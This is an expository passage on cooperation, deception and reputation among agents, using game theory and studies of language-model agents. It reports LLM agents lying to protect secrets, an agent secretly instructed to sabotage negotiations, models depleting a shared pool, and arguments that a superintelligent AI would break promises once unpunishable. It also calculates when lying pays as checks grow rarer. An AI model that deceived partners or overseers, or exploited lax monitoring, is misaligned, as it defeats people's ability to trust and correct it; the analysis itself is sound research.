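A king that empties the pool early gives up points it could have earned later. If the other three take $9 each, $93 is left. The king gets 31 points if it takes everything, but this ends the game. If it takes nothing, it gets 23.25 points, the pool refills, and it can earn the same amount in each later round. Yet GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what was left, so these collapses are poor evidence about what a shrewd ruler would do.

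GPT-4o and o3 came closer to playing shrewdly. In their surviving runs, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. This looked like cooperation for 11 rounds, but the king may have held back only because it still needed the pool. These models are all older than the best current systems, which may plan further ahead.

### When one side expects to outgrow the other

Cooperation can have a last round even without a deadline, if one agent becomes strong enough to do without its partner. Suppose Ada and Ben both know that her no-deal payoff, now 1, will jump to 8 in round 10. From then on no deal can benefit them both, so they know round 9 is their last chance to cooperate. The deal therefore fails in round 9 and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. Each of them loses 3.5 points in each of the nine rounds, although Ada needs Ben as much as ever in most of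 them.

The deal is more likely to last if nobody knows when Ada will outgrow Ben. Suppose she has a fixed chance *h* of outgrowing him in each round. Once she has, she gets 8 whether or not she ever cheated him, so she counts only the losses from the rounds before that. The condition becomes *δ*(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.63. At a discount factor of 0.9, the deal survives if *h* is below about 30%. Slow or unpredictable growth therefore harms the deal much less than a known date does.

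Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this problem to AI systems that can plan strategically, are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with humanity's. Like the Center on Long-Term Risk, he builds on Fearon's work on the causes of war. He thinks humans and AI would find it especially hard to commit to a deal, because AI capabilities grow with more data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and might grow faster if AI systems began improving themselves. Each side would expect the balance of power to shift, which would change the terms of any deal.

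Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring them better, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. A cap addresses the problem most directly, because it keeps both sides in need of each other. Better measurement would reduce the risk that the two sides fight because they disagree about who would win, but if it also revealed when AI would overtake humanity, both sides would know which round was the last. Institutions can help while both sides still have the power to uphold them.

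*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a more extreme case. People who could still shut down a young AI system offer to let it become far more capable than they are. In return, it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. The essay gives two reasons not to make this deal. The system probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, and once it was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking one.

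The second reason fits Ada's calculation. If she would lose nothing in the future by breaking the deal, no discount factor is high enough to make her keep it. The essay compares such a system with the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

The first reason is less certain. According to the essay, people have a sense of honour because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to calculate when cheating would benefit them. Training is unlikely to reproduce that shortcut in a machine. But OpenAI's model cooperated even when the future counted for almost nothing, so training can produce an agent that behaves well without a selfish reason to. The essay concedes that weaker AI systems may keep deals, and that many rulers in history generously rewarded even foreign supporters. It predicts that such good behaviour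 will fail in a superintelligence, which it compares to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four. Tests of current models can't settle whether that prediction is right.

Even a system that would keep its promise has to convince people that it would. The essay compares the problem to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that the seller is honest, and more promises from the seller don't help. The essay says the deal could work if people could examine the young system and correctly predict how its successor would decide, but argues that they can't.

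Neither argument rules out deals that both sides complete while they still need each other. Ben can reasonably take plan B now in exchange for plan A next week, even if he would be foolish to accept a promise to be kept after Ada no longer needs him. The essay's bargain is dangerous because people give up all their control over the system at once and get what they were promised only afterwards.

Ben may also be able to limit Ada's growth if it depends on his money. If her discount factor is 0.9, the deal under Nash's rule holds until her no-deal payoff reaches about 6.7, so he could help her grow in small steps and stop before then. He can't rely on this limit if she can grow without him.

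## Deceiving the partner, and guarding against it

So far, Ben has noticed at once whenever Ada ran plan A in a round assigned by lot to plan B. If she can hide this, she may get the extra points and keep receiving his payments.

Suppose Ada takes the money for plan B, carries out plan A, and tells Ben that plan B went badly because of the weather. She is deceiving him, and she would still be deceiving him if she only showed him real photographs of the rain and let him draw the false conclusion himself.

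Keeping a confidence differs from deception. If a supplier has told Ada its prices in private, she can tell Ben that she isn't free to discuss them, so he knows she is withholding something. Honest error is different too, because if Ada sincerely tells him that plan A is better for them both and it turns out worse, she has misled him without meaning to. Bluffing is closer to deception. When Ben says he won't take less than 8, though he would take 7.5, he hopes to mislead Ada, but both of them know that people inflate their demands, so she can discount what he says. Inventing a rival's offer of 8 goes beyond bluffing, because she has no reason to expect that claim to be inflated.

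### When a lie pays

At a discount factor of 0.9, the one-in-four lottery makes Ada's future with Ben worth 31.5 points more to her than no deal. She gains 6 points by running plan A in place of plan B. If Ben has probability *p* of discovering the lie and would then never pay again, she expects to lose 31.5*p*, so she gains on average by lying if *p* is below 6/31.5, or 19%. This limit is the same whether she plans to lie once or every time the lottery picks plan B, as long as each lie carries the same risk. It would be lower if Ben also warned her other partners.

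If Ada's no-deal payoff rises to 5, her future with Ben is worth only 13.5 points more than no deal, and lying benefits her on average if the chance of discovery is below 44%. If it rises to 7, the difference is only 4.5 points, and lying benefits her even if Ben is certain to find out. Greater capability can therefore encourage deception, both because Ada can hide a lie better and because she loses less if Ben discovers it.

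Lenient penalties make this worse. Withholding for three rounds was enough to deter a breach that Ben was sure to see. The same penalty deters a hidden breach only if the chance of discovery is at least 70%, because Ada loses only about 8.5 points when she is penalized.

An agent that cheats can blame a poor result on bad luck, but the excuse becomes less believable with repetition. Suppose an honestly run plan B gives a poor result one time in ten, and Ben starts out 5% sure that Ada always cheats. After one poor result he should be 34% sure, and after two in a row 84%. Occasional cheating is harder to detect. If Ada cheats in one plan B round in ten, she will have about four poor results in 20 rounds instead of two, but an honest agent would have four or more 13% of the time.

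### Why talk can still be informative

Ben can learn something even from a partner who would lie if it paid. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver. Messages of this kind, which cost nothing to send and which nobody can check, are called *cheap talk*. In their model, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and under further assumptions the messages tell the receiver more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem itself was right.)

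Suppose Ada knows the best budget for a job, and Ben knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Ben wants to pay exactly the best amount, and Ada wants him to pay $10 more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between what Ben pays and what they want him to pay. If Ben believed the exact figures Ada gave him, she would add $10 to them. He would learn to subtract $10, she would then add $20, and soon he could learn nothing about the best budget from her figures.

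But she can credibly tell him whether the best budget is below or above $30. He then pays the middle of the range she names, which is $15 for "below" and $65 for "above". When the best budget is $20, she wants $30, which is closer to $15 than to $65, so she tells the truth. She would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "above" would raise the payment too much. When the best budget is exactly $30, she wants $40, which is equally far from both payments.

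The table applies a rule from Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, to different conflicts of interest.

| How much more Ada wants than Ben | Most ranges she can credibly distinguish | Boundaries between them | Ben's typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 7 | $2, $9, $19, $33, $51, $74 | $6 |
| $5 | 3 | $13, $47 | $13 |
| $10 | 2 | $30 | $18 |
| $25 or more | 1 | None | $29 |

The ranges are narrower at the low end, where Ada argues against her own interest. The vagueness also hurts her. When she wants $10 more than Ben does, his payments typically miss the amount she wants by about $20. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, they would miss it by $10.

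These are the best results possible through talk alone. Wolitzky points out that another stable pattern always exists, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful.

A buyer can sometimes believe even a seller that only wants a sale. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one sells. The seller knows what each is worth to a buyer, who will take at most one. The seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by truthfully saying which good is better, and the buyer gains too.

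### Invented tasks and feigned indifference

Some rules for sharing work make lying pointless. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies agents that save effort by exchanging tasks. Each agent declares its tasks, and the agents then divide the work using Nash's rule. An agent can lie by hiding a task, by inventing a "phantom" task that it couldn't produce if asked, or by inventing a "decoy" task that it could.

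In one example, two postmen each have letters for addresses *a* and *b*. They agree to go to one address each and toss a coin to decide who goes where. Going to *a* saves a postman 2 units of travel and going to *b* saves him 4, so each can expect to save 3 on average. Then one of them falsely claims to have a letter for *c*, a distant address beyond *b*. The other won't go that far, so the liar gets the trip to *b* and saves 4, without going on to *c*.

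The lie fails if one postman has to deliver everything and they draw lots for the job, with odds that give both the same expected saving. Suppose *a* is 2 km from the post office, *b* is 1 km away on another road, and *c* is 3 km beyond *b*, which gives the same savings as before. If both postmen list their letters honestly, each has a 50% chance of making the 6 km round trip and saves 3 km on average. If one of them invents the letter for *c*, he appears to face a 12 km trip alone. He therefore appears to gain more from sharing, so his chance of having to deliver everything rises to 75% and his real average saving falls to 1.5 km. He also risks exposure, because the other postman will ask for the letter if he draws the job.

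Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under all-or-nothing lotteries like this one, no lie benefits the liar if the costs are *concave*, meaning that adding a task to a list never raises the cost by more than adding it to just part of that list would. Sending faxes and delivering letters on roads without loops both meet this condition. On roads with loops, a decoy can still benefit the liar. In another postal example, a decoy raises the liar's average saving from 1.5 to 1.72 and cuts the partner's from 1.5 to 0.5. An agent that knows only that its own tasks cost more than its partner's can construct a decoy that may help it and can't hurt it.

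Agents can also gain by pretending to want less than they do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, studying agents whose actions have side effects, describe two agents stacking blocks. Each would need eight moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can reach both goals in eight, so each saves four. If one agent pretends that a much simpler arrangement would satisfy it, the other has to make six of the eight moves. The liar makes two and still gets the arrangement it wanted, because its partner needed the same one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no rule that would make honesty the best strategy in such settings when goals are private.

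Ada could do the same by saying that she doesn't mind the rubble on a building site, so that Ben pays to clear it. He can test her by offering a plan that leaves the rubble where it is.

### Honesty against confidentiality

Agents may also deceive to protect a secret. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied this in a simulated company where language-model agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the employees had privately told friends that they wouldn't work with a colleague who had harassed them, but one of the two had to work with that colleague. The agents had instructions not to reveal private matters, but the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons.

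Each employee's agent could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give way. Of 140 agents built on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Forty-one of these made false claims, and another 66 gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The other 28 didn't deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with the work properly assigned. Some agents proposed a coin toss, but the other agent usually refused. In one of the two runs where the agents tossed a coin, the loser ignored the result.

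Agents given stronger confidentiality instructions revealed the secret less often but were not more honest. The share of agents that revealed it fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 29% with a general one and 1% with a strict one. The share that deceived was about 59% with no confidentiality instruction, 76% with the general one and 69% with the strict one. Adding an instruction never to lie made no clear difference.

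One reason may be that the agents talked themselves out of their doubts. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had first acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those 20 then argued the doubt away.

A model's honesty in one situation was also a poor predictor of its honesty in another. Eleven of 20 agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. In a variant that gave the agent an excuse, an appointment it could have moved, the same model used the excuse in eight of ten runs. The variant had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

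These results all come from one scenario, so the rates may not carry over to others. The scenario was also designed so that staying silent had bad consequences. Ben would create similar pressure if he insisted on a reason for every objection, which would give Ada a motive to invent reasons. He could avoid this by accepting "I can't tell you why" and asking which plans she would agree to.

### Betrayal after a long honest record

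Suppose Ben checks half of the rounds at random, and a check always exposes a lie. Lying would then lose Ada an average of 15.75 points for a gain of 6, so she is honest even if she cares only about her own score. If Ben relaxes after 20 honest rounds and checks only one round in ten, her expected loss falls to 3.15 points and she starts to lie. Her 20 honest rounds are evidence of how she behaves when he checks half the time, but weaker evidence of how she behaves when he rarely checks.

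Ben can safely reduce his checks to about one round in five, as long as she can't predict which rounds he will check. If a check catches a lie only half the time, he needs to check about two rounds in five. He also has to watch for changes in her position. If her no-deal payoff rises to 5 while she is building up her record, checking one round in five is no longer enough, even though her character hasn't changed.

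High stakes are another danger. If Ben checks half of the rounds, Ada gains by lying in any round worth more than about 2.6 times the usual amount. Ben should always check such rounds, though even that won't deter her in the very largest ones.

How much Ben can check depends partly on who controls the two agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings:

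- One organisation governs every agent.
- Several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

With each step, the deploying organisation has less control over the system and depends more on shared rules and public infrastructure. If Ada and Ben belong to one company, it can inspect both agents' records and decide for itself how likely it is to discover a lie. If they belong to different companies, Ben's company should get the right to inspect Ada's records before he relies on her. On the open internet, he may have to depend on what he can observe himself. The framework maps risks and controls but doesn't measure how often agents betray each other.

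### Deceiving a partner for its own good

Ada might also lie to help Ben. Suppose they both want the better plan, and Ben is about to set aside his money for plan B. Ada is 98% sure that plan A is better, but she can't explain why in time. If she lies and tells him plan B has become impossible, she expects each of them to gain almost 6 points. The argument for lying is that Ben would get more of what he wants.

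But Ada is less likely to be right when she is tempted to lie. Suppose her judgement is right 90% of the time and Ben's 70%, and their errors are independent. She has a reason to lie only when they disagree, and she is right in 79% of those cases. The lie therefore gains each of them 3.5 points on average, rather than the 4.8 it would gain if she were right 90% of the time.

The lie also stops Ben from correcting her. He may know about a new regulation that rules out plan A, and he would have mentioned it if she had argued openly. He may also rely on the lie elsewhere, for example by selling land he had kept for plan B.

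If Ben discovers the lie, he may discount what Ada says later, even when it is true. With these figures, her honest advice raises each player's average payoff from 7.2 to 8.4. If Ben stopped listening to her, each would lose 1.2 points a round, worth 10.8 at a discount factor of 0.9. The well-meant lie is therefore worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below about 33%. This limit is higher than the 19% for the selfish lie, but it shouldn't reassure Ben, because if he is unlikely to discover a lie, he is also unlikely to correct Ada's mistake.

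Instead of deceiving Ben, Ada can often offer the guarantee described earlier and make up his loss if plan A turns out worse. With a 79% chance of being right, she would give him 1.2 points on average and still expect to do 2.3 points better than under plan B.

Well-meant deception seems easiest to defend in an emergency, when a brief lie prevents serious harm and the deceiver admits it soon afterwards. An agent can also consent to deception in advance, as employees do when they agree to let their company test them with fake phishing emails.

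### Making lies unprofitable

Ben's simplest defence is to rely on claims he can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Ben can get closer to the second case by asking Ada for receipts from plan B's suppliers instead of her account of the weather. She can still leave things out, but he will notice if a receipt is missing.

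Ben can also consult a second source. Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two informed senders the same question, follows their advice if they agree, and does something both dislike if they don't. Neither gains by lying if the other is honest. Ben could ask Ada and another planner separately what a job should cost, and pay nothing if their figures are far apart. This fails if they agree on the same lie beforehand.

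Ada's advice doesn't always become more useful when the partner has information of his own. Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that the receiver's information can make an expert's messages less informative. This may be because the expert risks less by exaggerating when the receiver's own information will partly correct the error.

Paying in stages helps against hidden breaches as well as open ones. The table shows how likely discovery must be to keep her honest when the discount factor is 0.9 and Ben can check each payment separately.

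| Ada's no-deal payoff | One payment per round | Two half payments | Four quarter payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 7 | Even 100% is too low | 65% | 32% |

In the first two rows, Ben makes about as many checks in total as before, but loses less when he misses a lie. In the last row, staged payments make honesty possible where a single payment couldn't.

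Ada could also leave a deposit with a third party, which she would lose if she were caught lying. A deposit of 7.5 points is enough to remove her gain from lying when the no-deal payoff is 7, there is one payment per round and the chance of discovery is 50%. The forfeited deposit shouldn't go to Ben, because he would then have a reason to accuse her falsely.

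## Building and reading reputations

Ben can judge Ada by her earlier partners' experience as well as his own. They know whether she kept her word to them, and her later partners may hear how she treated Ben. An agent's *reputation* is what others, including those who have never dealt with it, expect of it based on its record.

### From a record to an expectation

Suppose ten earlier partners report on Ada. Eight say that she kept her promise and two say that she broke it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such reports into a probability with a simple rule:

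expected reliability = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

Ada's score is 9/12, or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, under which every rate of promise-keeping is equally likely before any reports arrive. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and one good report raises the score to 0.67. If Ada promises plan B in a single meeting and Ben takes 0.75 as the chance that she means it, he can expect 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 from paying her, compared with 4 from no deal.

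A score based on a longer record is more reliable. With 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, the score rises only slightly, to 0.79, but its typical error falls from 0.12 to 0.04. Partners can also split a report, for example by counting it as half good and half bad if Ada did only part of what she promised.

Old reports may describe an agent that has since changed, so Jøsang and Ismail add a *forgetting factor*. With a factor of 0.9, every earlier report loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives. Ada's score now depends on the order of her ten reports: it is 0.79 if the two breaches came first and 0.66 if they came last.

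The factor also limits how much a long record counts. However long Ada behaves well, her good reports never add up to more than 10, so her score never exceeds 11/12, or 0.92. One breach then lowers it to 0.83, and honest behaviour raises it to 0.89 after ten rounds and 0.91 after twenty. With a factor of 0.5, one breach would lower her score much further, from 0.75 to 0.50, but three honest rounds would bring it back to 0.72.

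The basic beta model assumes that an agent has a fixed chance of behaving well, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out. Forgetting allows for slow changes in that chance, but it doesn't help with an agent that behaves well when the stakes are low and badly when they are high.

### When partners change

If Ada meets each partner only once, nobody she cheats can punish her later. Reputation can take the place of repeated meetings if her next partner refuses to cooperate with her because of how she treated the last one. Biologists and economists call this *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others.

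Ada's record keeps her to her word only if most new partners check it. Suppose a breach stays on the record permanently, and a fraction *i* of new partners check the record and refuse to pay if they find one. After her first breach she has no reputation left to protect, so she runs plan A with everyone who hasn't checked. She then averages 9 − 8*i* a round, compared with 4.5 from the one-in-four lottery. At a discount factor of 0.9, she keeps her word only if at least 65% of partners check. When she dealt with Ben alone, a 19% chance of discovery was enough.

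Ada's partners also need a norm for judging one another. Suppose Ada has cheated Cleo, so Ben refuses to pay Ada. Dev, who may deal with Ben next, must decide whether to hold the refusal against him. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares four norms. Under all four, helping an agent with a good reputation is good and refusing to help one is bad. The norms differ in how they judge the treatment of agents with a bad reputation.

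| Norm | Helping an agent with a bad name | Refusing to help one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring and shunning, Ben damages his reputation by punishing Ada. Under the other two norms he keeps his good reputation, but only if Dev also believes that Ada is a cheat. If Dev hasn't heard about Cleo, he sees Ben refuse an apparently decent partner and lowers his opinion of Ben. Someone else then refuses to help Ben, and a third party who thinks well of Ben lowers their opinion of that agent. Pires and Santos call this the punishment dilemma.

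In one model, 100 agents can each give up some of their own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit, and they copy successful strategies. When every agent kept its own private opinions of the others, cooperation stayed close to zero under three of the norms. Cooperation was higher under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, but stayed below 65%.

Pires and Santos then added an artificial agent that helped only those it considered good. Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rose sharply even when only a small share of meetings were with this agent. Under the other two norms, the share had to be larger before cooperation jumped, but then nearly everyone cooperated. The artificial agent made it easier to tell cheats from cooperators, partly because it judged agents from its own dealings with them. An artificial agent that helped everybody lowered cooperation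 under the first two norms.

No people took part, and in the model the artificial agent makes the same errors as everyone else but has no motive to favour anyone. With enough meetings, most of the other agents stopped judging for themselves and helped everyone, leaving the artificial agent to refuse the cheats. A shared judge that favoured some agents could do a lot of damage in such a population.

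### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether language-model agents can form useful reputations and use them. Five agents, representing parties to a city project such as a delivery company, the transport department and a couriers' guild, had to settle five issues with four options each. They took turns proposing a complete deal, which passed if four of the five agents, including the proposer, accepted it. After 15 failed proposals, the game ended without a deal.

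Each of the five agents had private scores for the options and a minimum it should accept. Of the four honest agents, some were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for well above their minimum, and others were pragmatic deal-makers. The fifth agent, an aviation safety board, had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. It was instructed to stay plausible and avoid looking like a constant blocker. In every game, between seven and ten of the 1,024 possible deals met the minimums of all four honest agents. Those four could pass a deal without the safety board, but only if they all voted for it.

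The same five parties played 20 games in a row. They carried no transcripts from one game to the next, only a private trust score for each of the others, which they updated in one of three ways:

- Under the beta rule, the model counted good and bad events and a program calculated the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- With a fixed checklist, the model scored five kinds of behaviour, such as casting a deciding vote against a deal or voting against its own stated priorities.
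- In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In games with two hard bargainers and two deal-makers, the agents gave the obstructer their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game with every method. Over all 20 games, the free-form method worked best for Gemini, at about 98%, and worst for Grok, at 75% to 89%. The checklist worked best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta rule came second for both, at 89% or more.

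Some agents also received advice on using the scores. They were told to give less weight to claims from low-scoring parties, treat a persistent blocker's vote as lost, and satisfy everyone else. The table shows how often games with one hard bargainer and three deal-makers ended in agreement.

| Trust scores | Gemini, no advice | Gemini, with advice | Grok, no advice | Grok, with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
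| None | 36.5% | not tested | 45.5% | not tested |
| 0.5 for everyone | not tested | 31.0% | not tested | 49.0% |
| Random | not tested | 33.5% | not tested | 55.5% |
| Beta rule | 45.0% | 46.0% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Checklist | 43.0% | 42.5% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 48.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Without advice, no scoring method raised agreement by more than chance could explain, but with advice, Grok's agreement rose by up to 23 points. The scores also had to be informative, since identical or random scores produced no statistically clear gain even with the same advice.

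Sarker and colleagues also tested whether advice helped agents form better trust scores or make better use of them. They took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had advice. Agreement rose by 25 points on average, nearly as much as when the agents also formed their scores with advice. Sarker and colleagues define the *trust–agreement gap* as the difference between how often agents agree and how often they could agree by making the best use of the same trust scores.

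The agents' private reasoning suggests why the gap arose. In many failed games, a hard bargainer rejected an honest proposal that met its minimum, and the obstructer rejected it too. A deal could pass with one rejection but not two, so the hard bargainer's vote was decisive, but it noticed this in under 1% of cases. One agent reasoned that the deal would fail however it voted, because the untrusted party would vote no.

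The advice came close to a worked solution for this voting rule, so Grok may have needed help with counting votes as much as with trust. The result also depends heavily on Grok. Gemini gained at most 16 points over having no scores, and adding advice did not clearly help or hurt Gemini under any method. In most cases where a Gemini agent cast the deciding vote against a deal, it had ignored its trust scores or set them aside. With two hard bargainers, Grok's largest gain shrank to 12 points and Gemini had no clear gain. Both models are well behind the best current ones, and the obstructer's instructions never changed.

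Gemini also distrusted the wrong agents. When it used the checklist with two hard bargainers, most of its votes on distrusted proposers concerned honest hard bargainers, and fewer than a third concerned the obstructer.

### A reputation for never giving way

Grok's hard bargainers made the opposite mistake. In one condition they gave the obstructer an average trust score of 0.56, while the deal-makers gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took the obstructer's constant refusals as a sign of reliability. An agent that always refuses is predictable, but a reputation for never conceding can delay a compromise for a long time, unlike a reputation for keeping one's word, which encourages partners to compromise.

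*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) showed how even a small chance that someone is truly stubborn can delay agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben can make a binding agreement about one project. Ada demands a fair coin toss between the plans, worth 6 to each. Ben demands plan B, worth 3 to her and 9 to him. Compared with no deal, each gains 5 by getting their own demand and 2 by giving way.

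Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is stubborn and will never give way. If Ben were sure that Ada was stubborn, he would give way at once, so a flexible Ada wants to look stubborn, which she can do by holding out. Ben reasons the same way, so the negotiation becomes a *war of attrition*, in which each waits for the other to give up.

Suppose each month of delay shrinks the gains by 10%. An agent that waits a month before giving way loses about 0.2 points, but gains 3 if the other gives way first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other gives way that month is at least 0.2/3, or about 7%. In equilibrium, each agent gives way at this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between giving way and waiting.

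Every month without a concession makes Ada and Ben each more confident that the other is stubborn. If neither has conceded after about 35 months, both are certain, because a flexible agent would have done so by then. Two stubborn agents never agree. A flexible agent is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so it expects no more than it would get by conceding on the first day, which is 3 for Ada and 6 for Ben. Nash's lottery would have given them 4.5 and 7.5.

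Now suppose Ada still has a 10% chance of being stubborn, but Ben has only a 5% chance. Each must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment, because a flexible agent that was sure its partner was stubborn would stop waiting and give way. Ben's reputation therefore has to catch up at the start, so he gives way immediately with probability 1 − 5/10, or 50%. If he doesn't, Ada raises her estimate that he is stubborn to 10%, and they continue as before. Ben's expected payoff stays at 6. Ada's rises to 4.5, so being thought twice as likely to be stubborn gets her only what Nash's lottery would have given her without the waiting.

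Patience also affects who gives way. Suppose Ada and Ben again have the same chance of being stubborn, but Ada loses only 5% a month to delay. The probability that Ben gives way immediately is then 68% if that chance is 10%, 90% if it is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. This agrees with Abreu and Gul's finding that, as stubbornness becomes very rare, delay disappears and more patient agents get better terms.

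Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (*Bargaining and reputation*) tested the model in the laboratory and found that people do imitate stubborn types. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (*Reputational Spillovers*, 2026) note that people in these experiments made more aggressive demands and fought for longer than the theory predicts. They also cite data from eBay's bargaining platform, where only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement and many ended without any agreement.

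In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) let one side threaten to go to a court that can tell whether that side's demand is justified. Having this option can weaken that side. If Ada says she has evidence but never goes to court, Ben starts to doubt that she has any. When chances to go to court come often enough, not going would make Ben doubt her so much that she accepts his terms immediately.

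Ada can try to keep both reputations, but they conflict if she has announced that she will never take less than 6. She would then have to break her word to accept 4.5, or lose the deal. She can avoid this by telling Ben what she prefers without swearing to refuse everything else. Those who score her can also distinguish firmness from bad faith. The beta instructions in Sarker and colleagues' study told agents that firmness or refusal alone should not affect a score. An agent earned a bad mark if it demanded an option, got it and then raised a new objection without explanation.

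### One reputation in two negotiations

Suppose Ada negotiates with Ben and Cleo at the same time, and each can see when she gives way to the other. Ada has a 10% chance of being stubborn, Ben has 5% and Cleo has 20%. In separate negotiations, Ben would give way to Ada at once half the time, and Ada would give way to Cleo at once half the time. But if Ben sees Ada give way to Cleo, he knows she is flexible. He no longer has any reason to give way, so she has to give way to him as well.

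Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that giving way now hurts Ada more because it settles both disputes against her. She and Cleo, the strongest opponent, end up worse off than if the two negotiations were separate. Ben, the weakest, ends up better off. His gain and Ada's loss both grow with the stakes in her dispute with Cleo.

| Ada's reputation for stubbornness | Effect on Ada | Effect on the opponents |
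| --- | --- | --- |
| At least as strong as both opponents' | None | None |
| Between the two | Loses | The stronger loses and the weaker gains |
| Weaker than both opponents' | None in total | The stronger loses and the weaker gains |

Keeping the details of an agreement secret may not protect Ada's reputation for toughness. If Ben learns only that Ada and Cleo have reached an agreement, he has more reason to think that Ada is flexible, and she may have to give way to him immediately. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser compare her to a government that owes money to several groups of creditors and can't look tough to one group after yielding to another. They use the comparison as an illustration and don't test it on debt negotiations.

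A record of keeping promises doesn't cause this problem. When Ada honours her agreement with Cleo, she gives Ben a reason to trust her and is still just as free to compromise with him.

### How reputations mislead

Ada can escape a bad record by changing her name. With two good reports and eight bad ones, her score under the beta rule is 0.25, but a newcomer's score is 0.5. Ben pays for a promise of plan B whenever he thinks the chance that Ada will keep it is above one in six. To protect himself, he would have to give newcomers a starting score below that, but then honest newcomers would never get a first deal.

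A fee for each new name works better. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fee of about 6.7 points removes the gain from breaking one promise and coming back under another name. An honest newcomer would earn it back in about two rounds of the one-in-four deal.

Agents can also inflate one another's ratings. If a friend files 20 good reports about Ada, her score rises to 0.95 before she has dealt with anyone else. Jøsang and Ismail propose discounting each report by the reputation of the agent that made it. Suppose Cleo reports eight good dealings with Ada and two bad ones, and Ben has found Cleo's advice good eight times and bad twice. Her ten reports then count as only 2 good and 0.5 bad, which gives Ada a score of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Reports from agents whose advice Ben has never tried don't affect the score. This protects him from reports by invented friends, but it also excludes honest reports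 from strangers.

Some agents build a good reputation so that they can use it to deceive others. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

To guard against this, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions. Ben could weight each report by the size of that deal compared with the one he is considering. If Ada has made 20 honest sales, each a hundredth of the size of the new deal, they count as 0.2 good reports, and her score for this deal drops from 0.95 to 0.55. Occasional cheating is harder to discourage. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent that cheats in every tenth round keeps a score between 0.79 and 0.87. This score summarizes its record fairly but doesn't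 show whether it will cheat in the next round.

Reputation can also be unfair to weak agents. Suppose Ada breaks four promises out of ten because she gains from it, and Ben fails at four jobs out of ten because they are too hard for him. Both score 0.58, even though Ben may be perfectly reliable at easier work and Ada would cheat there too if she gained enough. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, players who ran out of chips would have got the same bad mark as those who chose to keep theirs.

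Guttmann and Zukerman (2005), in *Voting Policies that Cope with Unreliable Agents*, treat ability and bad faith separately in their model of teamwork. They also show how a team can overlook an able agent. In their example, two lifeguards choose which of three lifeguards should perform each rescue. The three have average performances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two who choose begin with random opinions that happen to favour the weakest, and they don't send the best one until the fourth rescue, after the other two have done badly.

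One of Guttmann and Zukerman's remedies for unreliable recommendations is to give more weight to votes for agents the team has already seen at work. This weighting made results steadier in their simulations, but it also makes untried agents less likely to get a first chance. Small trial jobs would give such agents a record without putting much at risk.

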